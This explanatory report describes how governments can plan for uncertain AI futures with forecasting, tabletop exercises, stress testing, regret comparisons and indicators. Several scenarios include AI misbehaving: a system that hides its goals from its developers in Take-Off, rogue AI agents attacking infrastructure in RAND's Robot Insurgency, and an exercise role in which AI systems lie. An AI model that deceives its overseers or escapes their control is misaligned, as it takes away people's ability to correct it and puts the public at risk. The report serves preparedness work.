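The team calculates the overall chance of a "yes" by multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results: 6% + 35% + 19% = 60%. If the answer is yes, the probability of "slows" falls from 30% to 10%, because "slows" accounts for 6 of those 60 points. If the answer is no, its probability rises from 30% to 60%.

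The method is useful before anyone knows the answer. If a panel of good forecasters gives the question an 85% chance, the team's own numbers, which imply 60%, must be wrong somewhere. The team may have given too much weight to a slowdown, or underestimated how far task lengths will rise even if progress slows. An official who prefers Slow Burn would have to say which, and commit to a probability that others can score at the end of 2027.

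The answer to a single question can mislead, because METR could change its test, or task lengths could rise while AI remained poor at work that is hard to check. A team should therefore ask several questions about each path, including some on other subjects, such as how far open-weight models are behind the best private ones. The Centre for Future Generations has already done part of this work by defining its nine factors precisely. One factor is whether anybody publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 calculations. A forecaster could add a deadline to that and give a probability today.

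Some important parts of a scenario will never make good forecasting questions. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals so well that its developers believe it is safe, so the answer to whether they have found a dangerous system would be "no" until it was too late. A government still has to prepare for that future because the damage would be so great, even though forecasters cannot tell it much about whether that future has begun.

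## Rehearsing decisions in exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis in stages to a dozen or so people, who play their real jobs or assigned ones. At each stage they have to decide what the government will do, with partial information and a time limit. A minister who orders a company to switch off a data centre may learn from a lawyer at the table that no law allows it. An official who only reads a scenario like Take-Off can agree that it would be a disaster and assume that some other department would deal with it, which is harder to do in an exercise.

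These exercises are small by military standards. According to INFORMS (2015), a professional society for operations research, a full US command exercise can involve thousands of participants and hundreds of support staff. A tabletop exercise needs as few as a dozen players and about as many people to run it. INFORMS also calls tabletop exercises a "low-threat way to air issues" and draw out dissent. When the crisis is imaginary, a junior official will find it easier to tell a minister that a plan won't work.

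### How to run one

1. Choose the decision to test. "Should we pay benefits before we have checked the claims?" works better than "AI and jobs", because the players can get it wrong.
2. Write a starting situation and two or three later events. Each event should force a new decision, ideally by taking away an option the players were relying on.
3. Assign roles. Include the people who would have to carry out the decision, a lawyer, and somebody to play the AI company.
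4. Run timed moves. The facilitator briefs the players and answers questions, and the players must then decide by the deadline even if they don't feel ready.
5. Record each decision, who made it, what they knew and which law or budget allowed it. If nobody can name a law, the notetaker writes "unknown".
6. Hold a review the same day, while people still remember why they hesitated.
7. Give each gap an owner and a date.

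The last step, acting on the lessons of an exercise, is the easiest to skip. The UK held a large pandemic exercise in 2016 but had not implemented many of its lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

### RAND's AI emergencies

RAND runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team, says RAND had run 52 of them by October 2025, using nine scenarios. Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. An exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so busy people can take part. The players usually play two turns, facing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

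*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. The players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computers around the world and have begun to take over factories.

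The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they wanted a much faster way to trace an attack. They also found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

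Players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but were unsure which ones those were or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's existing general sectors as a list of infrastructure to protect. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they planned to use for the response.

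In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the more aggressive responses would have bypassed normal government procedures. Officials can discover this in an afternoon exercise if someone asks for the legal basis of each decision.

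In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe running a third scenario ten times with 119 people, including senior government officials. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their other advice depended partly on whether they thought restricting AI models was more useful than targeting the people who might misuse them.

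RAND's European branch ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

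In the second turn, somebody released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. This was good design because it took away the players' main source of power, which was the pressure they could put on one company in the first turn. No company could recall a model that anyone could download.

The officials spent time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not tell which to protect first. The health ministry in the hospital example could fix that last problem now by listing which hospitals run the oldest software.

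### Canada's day of scenarios

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including serving security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) explains that the organisers combined three uncertainties: how fast AI progresses (five rates), whether people can control it, and whether one, two or many developers lead. From the 30 possible combinations, they chose five futures for 2030.

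The participants read a background paper and discussed the futures in small groups. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not describe assigned roles or timed decisions, so the day was closer to a guided discussion than to the procedure above. The groups recommended "improved interdepartmental coordination", AI incident reporting modelled on aviation safety, and archives that would survive an internet shutdown. These are sensible ideas, but because of the format, the recommendation on coordination does not specify which official lacked which power.

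The group that imagined China as the only country with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, identified no benefits. Some members said they would worry less if the United States developed it first, because it was Canada's ally. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada could only "hope to be on their good side". Organizers could have started a timed exercise from that answer and asked the foreign ministry what it would do on the first day.

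The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They left out a future in which AI matches people at most mental tasks but does not surpass them, because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once. That is a large assumption, and an employment ministry especially needs to rehearse the future they left out.

### Games with opponents

Players in RAND's crisis exercises respond to events written in advance, while teams in Intelligence Rising play the US, China and AI companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and have to respond to one another. By 2024, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had overseen 43 games in four years. They saw players reach international agreements that often proved hard to keep, and came to regard races between the teams as a source of instability.

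TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the world's most advanced chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its story of a race to superintelligence. In its exercise, one player plays the AI systems, whose goals may differ from their developers'. That player can negotiate, lie or change plans. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, by contrast, the rogue AI never communicates, so players can only guess its goals.

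Games with opponents are useful for studying rivalry and bargaining. A ministry that wants to test whether its procedures work usually learns more from a crisis scripted in advance, because it can give several groups the same events and compare what they do.

| Exercise | Size | Officials in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | One day, about 30 people | Serving officials, with researchers and company staff |
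| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Four runs, 50 people in total | Serving and former officials, about a third of the total |
| Viral Uplift, 2026 | Ten runs, 119 people in total | Senior officials, with analysts and other specialists |
| RAND in Europe, 2026 | Three runs, 15 to 20 people each | Senior officials |
| Intelligence Rising in Paris | One session, 12 people | Former officials, with academics and researchers |

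### An example for an employment ministry

Suppose in January 2027 a testing institute tells the employment ministry, in confidence, that a new AI model can do most remote office work, such as processing invoices and answering customers' emails. The developer plans to release it in 13 weeks. The ministry wants the exercise to test when its benefits agency should start preparing for more claims. The players are the minister, a finance official, the agency's head, a lawyer and someone from the testing institute. An outsider plays the developer.

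The first event comes in week 4. A newspaper reports the test results, and a payroll company with 9,000 staff tells the minister privately that it will cut half its office jobs after the release. The players have 30 minutes to decide whether to recruit more claims staff and what the minister will tell parliament.

The finance official will probably ask how many other employers plan to do the same, and the ministry may be unable to find out. The testing institute may have signed an agreement that bars it from sharing the results with the finance ministry. If the minister wants to delay the release, the lawyer has to say whether the government can require a delay or only request one.

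The second event comes in week 21, eight weeks after the release. The agency normally gets 20,000 new claims a week and can process 30,000. It is now getting 60,000, so its backlog grows by 30,000 a week. New staff take 24 weeks to recruit, vet and train. If the surge continues and the new staff can handle all of it, the size of the backlog depends on what the players decided earlier:

| Recruitment starts | New staff ready | Backlog by then |
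|---|---|---|
| Week 4, after the newspaper report | Week 28 | 210,000 claims |
| Week 21, when claims rise | Week 45 | 720,000 claims |

The players must now decide whether to pay people before checking their claims. They could also process the claims with the new AI model, which its developer is offering free for three months. The lawyer may be unable to name a law that allows either option. The head of the agency may also object to depending on the company whose product helped cause the surge.

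After the review, the ministry might write down three repairs:

| Gap | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| The institute cannot share results with the finance ministry | The institute's chief lawyer | 31 March 2027 |
| No clear power to pay before checks | The ministry's chief lawyer | 30 June 2027 |
| New claims staff take 24 weeks to prepare | The head of the benefits agency | 30 September 2027 |

Claims would probably rise more slowly in reality, because employers need time to reorganise. The designers chose a fast surge to put pressure on the agency. But the 24 weeks reflect how the agency works today, so its head can start shortening them whether or not the surge comes.

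### How much weight the results can bear

All these exercises have small samples. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted China's cooperation, but that cannot establish that most groups would. If only 47% of all possible groups wanted it, there would still be about a 5% chance that four groups picked at random would all want it. RAND also did not pick its groups at random, and it made small changes to the scenario between runs.

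The designers' choices also shape what players find. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it is not surprising that the players wanted better ways to trace an attack. The American team in Paris was told that its export ban had made war more likely, but this was the moderator's judgement, and a government should not treat it as evidence about how China would behave.

Players differ from real leaders, who have large staffs and careers to lose. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of current or former officials. So when players complained that the government could not shut down particular machines, some of them may not have known what powers it has. After the exercise, a lawyer or engineer should check that each reported gap is real before anyone spends money on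 closing it.

Serving officials reduce this problem because they know their powers and budgets, but they can also be more cautious, especially with their minister in the room. A ministry could run the exercise once with senior officials and again with their deputies, who often know better which procedures people actually follow.

Comparing exercises with real events would be a stronger test, but it is rarely possible. In mid-2022, RAND researchers who had built wargames about Russia over the previous eight years met to examine the opening months of its invasion of Ukraine. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* that most of those games had been about defending the Baltic states. Even a major war therefore tested them only partly. No real AI emergency has come close to the attack in Robot Insurgency.

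Repeating an exercise can at least show whether a proposed fix would help. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a tool that traces the attack quickly. If those players still cannot agree on a response, the government learns that faster tracing won't be enough.

A government cannot learn how likely the crisis is by repeating the exercise. The benefits agency faces a surge in every run because the designers put one there. If an exercise suggests that a legal power is missing, however, officials can confirm this by reading the law. A smooth exercise does not prove that a plan works, since the plan might have failed in a different event.

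Since vivid stories tend to feel more likely, a team that also wants forecasts from the players should collect them before the exercise starts.

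## Testing policies against the scenarios

A crisis exercise can reveal a missing legal power, but it follows one scenario and usually tests one decision. A government also has to choose between whole policies before it knows which future it will face. To do this, it can take a set of scenarios as given and assess how each policy would do in all of them.

GO-Science recommends three uses for its five scenarios. Officials can work back from a future they want, compare how a policy performs in each scenario, or check how a surprise would affect a plan.

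### Working back from a preferred future

Backcasting starts with a description of the future a government wants. The team then works backward to the present, identifying what would have to happen at each step. This counters the habit of starting with whatever is easiest to do this year. The team ends up with a shared picture of 2030 and a roadmap for getting there.

The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* gives a procedure for 8 to 16 people, which takes four to five hours over two workshops:

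1. Describe the preferred future (30 minutes).
2. List how it differs from today, under headings such as politics, technology and law (60 minutes).
3. Build a timeline back to the present and mark the events that must occur (40 to 50 minutes).
4. Score each of those events as wholly, partly or not at all within the team's control (40 minutes).
5. For events the team can control at least partly, work out who gains, who loses, what could get in the way and what to do now (40 minutes).
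6. For the other events, find out who controls them and how to influence those people (30 minutes).
7. Write the action plan.

The health ministry with the old hospital software might want every hospital to be off software that criminals can break into with AI by mid-2029. To meet that date, it has to sign contracts by June 2027. Before then it needs a list of the most exposed hospitals, the money, and suppliers with enough engineers. The ministry controls the list and shares control of the money with the finance ministry. It has almost no control over when somebody releases a capable hacking model, although that release sets the real deadline. The toolkit advises teams to keep such events on the timeline anyway. Most countries' AI plans will contain many of them, because a few American and Chinese companies build the leading models.

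In a 90-minute version, one group builds a timeline forwards from today while another works backwards from 2030, and neither looks at the other's board for half an hour. Steps that appear only on the backward timeline are worth a close look because they are probably missing from current plans.

A team that has spent five hours on a scenario it likes still knows little about how its plan would work in one it dislikes.

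### Stress testing

In a stress test, officials test a proposed policy against all five scenarios. For each, they ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose from it, and what they should start, stop or change today. They also look for actions that turn up in several scenarios, which are good candidates to do first. They should end with a stronger policy and a clear list of the assumptions it depends on.

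The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* worksheet sets out the order of the workshop. The facilitator displays the question on the wall, introduces the scenarios and the policy options, and then has the groups test the options. The Office's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) provides a grid for recording one of three verdicts on each option in each scenario: robust, modify or will not work.

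Suppose an employment ministry plans to pay for six-month courses for office workers who lose their jobs. Its grid might look like this:

| Scenario | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Modify | Junior staff lose most of the jobs, so the courses should suit them |
| Open Frontier | Modify | More people lose their jobs, so the scheme needs more places |
| Augmented Growth | Robust | There are many new jobs to train for |
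| Transformation Economy | Will not work | Half of those who lose their jobs find no other |
| Take-Off | Will not work | AI does almost all office tasks better than people |

The reasons for the verdicts are more useful than the verdicts themselves. In the last two scenarios, better courses would not help much because there would be too few jobs for the people who finish them. The ministry would need a way to support people who finish a course and remain unemployed, and it could start designing one now.

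The toolkit calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and says that a complex policy may need several rounds. GO-Science ran a workshop for the UK's environment department and the Environment Agency, using four scenarios about wireless technology to examine how networks of environmental sensors would cope with change. In an afternoon, a team can find out which details of a sensor network or a retraining scheme to study next, but it can't settle them.

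### Testing against shocks

Each scenario is a coherent story, so a plan can pass all five and still fail when something unexpected happens. GO-Science therefore suggests testing plans against three types of shock:

| Type of shock | GO-Science's example | An example for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that should work fails | Governments and companies agree safety checks, but nobody can test a general system for every use | The new software has a serious flaw too |
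| A trend that should continue stops | Large technology companies no longer catch up quickly when a rival takes the lead | The price of AI monitoring stops falling |
| Something unexpected happens | Every country supports the same safety standards | The main supplier goes bankrupt halfway through |

For each shock, officials ask whether it would make some of the scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their field, and what they could prepare. This gives them a list of weak points and contingency plans. Teams should include a few welcome shocks, such as the global agreement in the table. A country that had just built its own system of safety checks might have to replace it to join the agreement, which would be easier if the original law allowed for it.

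The people who wrote a plan are badly placed to invent the shocks used to test it, because they have already dealt with the problems they could think of. A ministry could instead ask its suppliers, its auditors and a few academics critical of the plan to write the shocks.

### How the UK health department adapted the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the GO-Science scenarios to find weak points in its existing strategies. It kept their structure but treated highly capable AI as a certainty. Its officials reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the open question was how the UK would use, govern and profit from it.

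They then redefined four of the other uncertainties for their own field. "Access" came to mean whether the health system has the equipment and skills to use AI on a large scale. "Security" came to mean whether rules can manage the risks without making the UK less competitive. "Adoption" included the risk of being locked in to one company's platform, and "global cooperation" included whether the UK builds its AI or buys it.

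The department kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put more strain on the system. Officials examined all three under the same headings: the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and fairness. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, partly to check that the scenarios were credible and complete. Officials removed names from the transcripts, sorted the comments by theme and revised the scenarios in response.

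Using the same headings throughout was a good decision because it lets readers compare the effects on care workers across different futures. The interviews could also reveal mistakes that AI specialists would miss, such as a scenario in which hospitals install new systems faster than they can train nurses.

Fixing AI capability in advance is harder to defend. It saves work, and the trends described earlier make it reasonable to expect rapid progress. But the department then tests its plans only in futures where AI works very well. If it planned to train fewer radiologists because AI would read most scans, the plan could look safe in all three scenarios and fail badly in Slow Burn, where hospitals would be short of radiologists for years. A department that wants to save effort could keep one slow scenario and use it only for plans that depend on AI succeeding.

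### Comparing policies by their regret

To choose between policies that each do well in some scenarios and badly in others, a team needs more than a grid of verdicts. It can score each policy in each scenario and calculate regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy would have done there.

Suppose a country that hosts several AI developers is considering three policies. It could wait and pass no new law until harm appears. It could pass a law now that gives a regulator powers in stages as AI advances. Or it could immediately require a licence for every advanced model. Officials score each policy out of 10 in each scenario. All the scores are invented:

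| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Staged powers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Full licensing now | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5.4 |

Waiting does best in Slow Burn, because companies avoid the cost of rules that turn out to be unnecessary. It scores 0 in Take-Off because parliament could not pass a law in time.

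The team calculates each policy's regret in a scenario by subtracting its score from the best score in that column. In Take-Off the best score is 7, so waiting has a regret of 7 and staged powers have a regret of 2.

| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Staged powers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
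| Full licensing now | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A cautious minister would choose the policy with the smallest largest regret, which is staged powers. This rule needs no probabilities.

A minister who thinks one scenario is much more likely than the rest may prefer to compare averages. Let *p* be the probability of Slow Burn, and suppose the other four scenarios are equally likely. Waiting then scores 9*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) on average, and staged powers score 7*p* + 6.25(1 − *p*). Waiting has the higher average only if *p* is above 2.75 ÷ 4.75, or about 58%. By the same calculation, licensing has the best average only if Take-Off is more than about 47% likely. The minister can therefore ask a panel of forecasters whether each scenario's probability is above its threshold, and doesn't need an exact figure.

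Staged powers lose much of their advantage if they start too late. If they score only 1 in Take-Off, their largest regret rises to 6, the same as for licensing, and licensing has the best average once Take-Off is more than about 23% likely. The country would then have to choose when each power begins as carefully as it chooses the power itself.

There is reason to be suspicious of these results, because a middle option often wins this kind of comparison and the people who prefer it usually set the scores. If a critic cuts the score for staged powers by 2 in every scenario, they are the best policy in none of the five and have the lowest average of the three, 4.4. They still win under the regret rule because their largest regret, 4, is still the smallest, and the rule favors a policy that is never far behind the best one, even if it never scores well.

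A team can reduce this problem by asking supporters of each policy to write the strongest version of it, and by having people who designed none of the policies score them. Scorers should write down their reasons before their scores. The team can then report which scores would have to change, and by how much, for another policy to rank first.

The reasons may also show that a score is wrong for a particular country. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, an American partnership controls the leading systems, and a British licensing law could not stop it from training a new one, so a UK team should probably give licensing less than 7 there. If the team gave it 4, licensing would not be the outright winner in any scenario.

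### Planning around what a government must be able to do

All these methods start with a policy and test it. In capability-based planning, planners instead start with many possible crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. "Capabilities" here means these government abilities, not AI test scores. A government that can quickly cut off a model's access to rented computers, for example, could use that power whether criminals had stolen the model or it had escaped its developer's control.

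The case for this approach comes partly from the UK's experience with pandemics. Influenza was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for it, but those preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*, the Cabinet Office acknowledges that the government had based its worst case for a pandemic on influenza, and says planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. If the government had asked what it would need in any pandemic, such as mass testing, it might have been better prepared for COVID-19.

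Defence and emergency planners have used the method for years. The United States derived a list of target capabilities from 15 national scenarios, but 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list. The UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody has yet applied the method seriously to AI, and in August 2026 they published a pilot.

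The team chose four classes of threat: a small group using AI to seize power, people losing control of AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no questions. The questions for cyberattacks were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. This makes it harder to fill the collection with one kind of crisis, though the choice of questions still limits which scenarios the team can find.

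They defined each capability as an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, raters answered five questions about a capability:

- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a scale of three?
- How much harm would using it do to others, on a scale of three?

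Governments can then apply different decision rules to the same answers. They can count how often a capability helps without causing severe harm, count only the cases in which it would change the course of the crisis, or consider only scenarios that threaten human existence.

Most of the rules gave similar rankings. Getting institutions to act and working with other countries came near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive actions, where getting institutions to act met the test in 4% of scenarios and containing a model's deployment came first with 32%. The team concluded that, if the pattern holds, a government could begin preparing before it has agreed on how likely each danger is or how much risk it will accept.

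That conclusion needs much more evidence. The team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and says it does not hold the results strongly. The rules also agree partly because four of the five accept any capability that helps at least moderately, and the only stricter rule is the one that changed the order. Coordination helps a little in nearly every crisis, so it will do well under any lenient rule. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 sets of judgements from each rater. The team also tried using language models as raters, but somebody would have to check those ratings against experts' before relying on them.

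The need for capabilities built in advance varied by threat. For loss of control of AI, a government would need a capability and be unable to improvise it in 62% of the combinations the team rated, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had built half of them might be hardly better off than one that had built none. As inexpensive first steps, the team recommends naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators officials could call on.

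Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the GO-Science scenarios for describing possible worlds without working out what a government would have to be able to do in them, though they accept that this may be a necessary first step. The criticism is fair, but GO-Science deliberately leaves that work to departments, and the health department did some of it. The larger gap is that nobody in the UK government has the job of combining the departments' answers into one list for AI.

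Governments can use the two kinds of scenario together. In a first check, the team found that all of its crises could happen in at least two of the five GO-Science worlds. But few could happen in Slow Burn, and most fit best in a world close to Take-Off. Anyone who thinks Take-Off is very unlikely will therefore see less need for the full list of crises.

### How much weight short timelines deserve

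That disagreement matters for many AI policies. Governments have reason to act at once if extremely capable AI may be only a few years away, but some of that effort will be wasted or harmful if it is decades away. Sarma and colleagues at RAND set out the arguments on both sides.

People who want governments to plan for an early arrival of transformative AI argue that preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing centres and skilled staff, which are useful anyway.

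Their opponents reply that preparation can do damage too. Large companies can afford to comply with strict rules, but start-ups may not be able to. Rules may also block open-source projects or stop people from using AI to defend computer networks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers gave up on, so this damage is easy to overlook beside a vivid disaster. If any small chance of catastrophe justifies spending more, the argument sets no obvious limit on spending.

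Both sides are partly right, because they often have different policies in mind. Suppose a testing institute costs £300 million over three years, while a licensing system costs £3 billion, including the cost to companies. Suppose also that either would prevent £30 billion of damage if very capable AI arrives in that time. The institute is worth its cost if the chance of this is above 1%, and the licensing system if it is above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 5% and another who puts it at 30% should therefore both support the institute and disagree only about the licensing system.

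Sarma and colleagues come to a similar view and recommend different timing for different policy fields. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Policies for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, as long as governments have already set up the benefit systems and training places.

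The best-known case against planning around an early date comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need years to rearrange their work around a new technology. They also think officials should not base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates differ enormously, and nobody has records of AI disasters comparable to the millions of past accidents that insurers use to estimate the chance of a car accident, or an exact model like the one that gives the odds of a poker hand.

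This objection is strong against estimates of the chance of human extinction. It is weaker against forecasts on the narrow, dated questions a ministry needs to answer within three years, such as whether an AI system will break into a test copy of the hospitals' software. Forecasters can build a track record on questions like that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a compromise between the two views may not work, because some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Licensing could help contain a superintelligence by limiting who has powerful models, but it would also leave the market to a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relies on it. Releasing powerful models freely would spread the means of defence, but it might also put something nobody can control into the world.

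They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They consider attempts to restrict access to powerful AI impractical, because the technical knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Early rules also tend to fix categories that later make little sense. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance high-risk, whether it is used to reject claims or only to turn scanned forms into text.

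Slow adoption would not protect the hospitals, because criminals can use a new tool immediately. But resilience helps them whichever side is right about timing, since replacing weak software protects hospitals from criminals with or without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have always allowed that they could be wrong, and they now say more about how. Narayanan's July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), says that the framework is correct "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written on open-ended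 research questions. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

### Measures that both sides accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the story of a race to superintelligence, to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The essay lists many shared views, which surprised its writers, but they still disagreed about the most important question, how soon AI will match people's abilities. The three forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

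| Measure | Where the two sides stand |
|---|---|
| Government experts who can test and track AI | Both support it |
| Public safety reports, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Both support them |
| Keeping today's AI from running critical systems by itself | Both support it, though the *AI 2027* forecasters might relax it for systems proven safe |
| Watching for rapid, secret progress inside AI companies | Both support it, but only the *AI 2027* forecasters expect such progress to lead to an explosion in capability |
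| Research on making AI follow human intentions | Both support it, but the *AI 2027* forecasters think far more depends on it |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | Both think it is generally good |
| Restricting who can build or obtain powerful models | Not among the shared proposals, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose it |

Agreement between the two sides is better evidence for a measure than for a forecast. They also agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so both sides were too cautious, at least about mathematics. The mistake barely weakens the case for audits or government experts, because each side supported them for its own reasons, which didn't depend on the forecast.

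Supporting a measure in principle also leaves its details unsettled. An audit can mean a week with a company's published model or months with full access to an unreleased one, which differ greatly in cost and in what they can find. A government could still pass most of the measures in the first four rows of the table now, because it would want them in all five GO-Science scenarios. For licensing, it could draft the law and train the staff now, but wait to bring the requirement into force. This preparation would cost little if AI progress slowed and save many months if it did not.

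## Setting indicators, triggers and dates for revision

A government that has drafted a licensing law and trained its inspectors still has to decide when to bring the law into force. The timing depends on how AI develops, so officials need indicators and triggers. An indicator is an observable measure that helps to show which scenario is coming true. A trigger is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a named body must act or review a policy.

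### Indicators that tell scenarios apart

A measure is useful here only if it would probably come out differently in different scenarios. The GO-Science scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, have equally capable AI but differ in how good the open-weight models are. The table gives two possible results by the end of 2027, with invented probabilities:

| Result | Chance in Slow Burn | Chance in Open Frontier |
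|---|---|---|
| METR reports a task length of 160 hours | 20% | 20% |
| Open-weight models trail the best by under three months | 15% | 75% |

For somebody who thought the two scenarios equally likely, the first result would leave the probability of Open Frontier at 50%, and the second would raise it to 83%. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already measures this gap. In July 2026 it found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

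Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose five areas to monitor, each connected to a question that divides forecasters:

| Area | What to watch | Status in early 2026 | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memory cannot solve | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones | Can current methods produce real reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks automated, and AI's part in new ideas | Large gains in productivity, but people choose the direction | Could AI speed up its own development? |
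| Economic use | Productivity by skill level, use beyond pilot projects, national statistics | Some workers gain, with no visible effect on national figures | How long after a capability appears does the economy change? |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading run | Are returns diminishing? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Security agencies' tests of hacking, biology and autonomous operation | Broad knowledge, but little ability to carry out complex operations alone | Can AI turn knowledge into action? |

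At least two of the status entries went out of date within months. FrontierMath was one of the newer tests on which AI performed well below experts, but by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly finished the test's hardest level. AISI also found in the spring that a model could complete long simulated cyberattacks by itself.

A government using the GO-Science scenarios would need to add to this list. The five areas don't cover how far open-weight models trail the leading models, or whether developers can control their own systems, the central problem in the Take-Off scenario. An employment ministry would also want data on vacancies and wages, to tell Augmented Growth from the Transformation Economy.

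### Two triggers, and whether AI has reached them

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers. If AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

By METR's usual measure, AI has not reached the first trigger. The best models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about one working week. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, this task length would reach two working weeks around the end of the year if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in April 2027 if it doubles every seven months.

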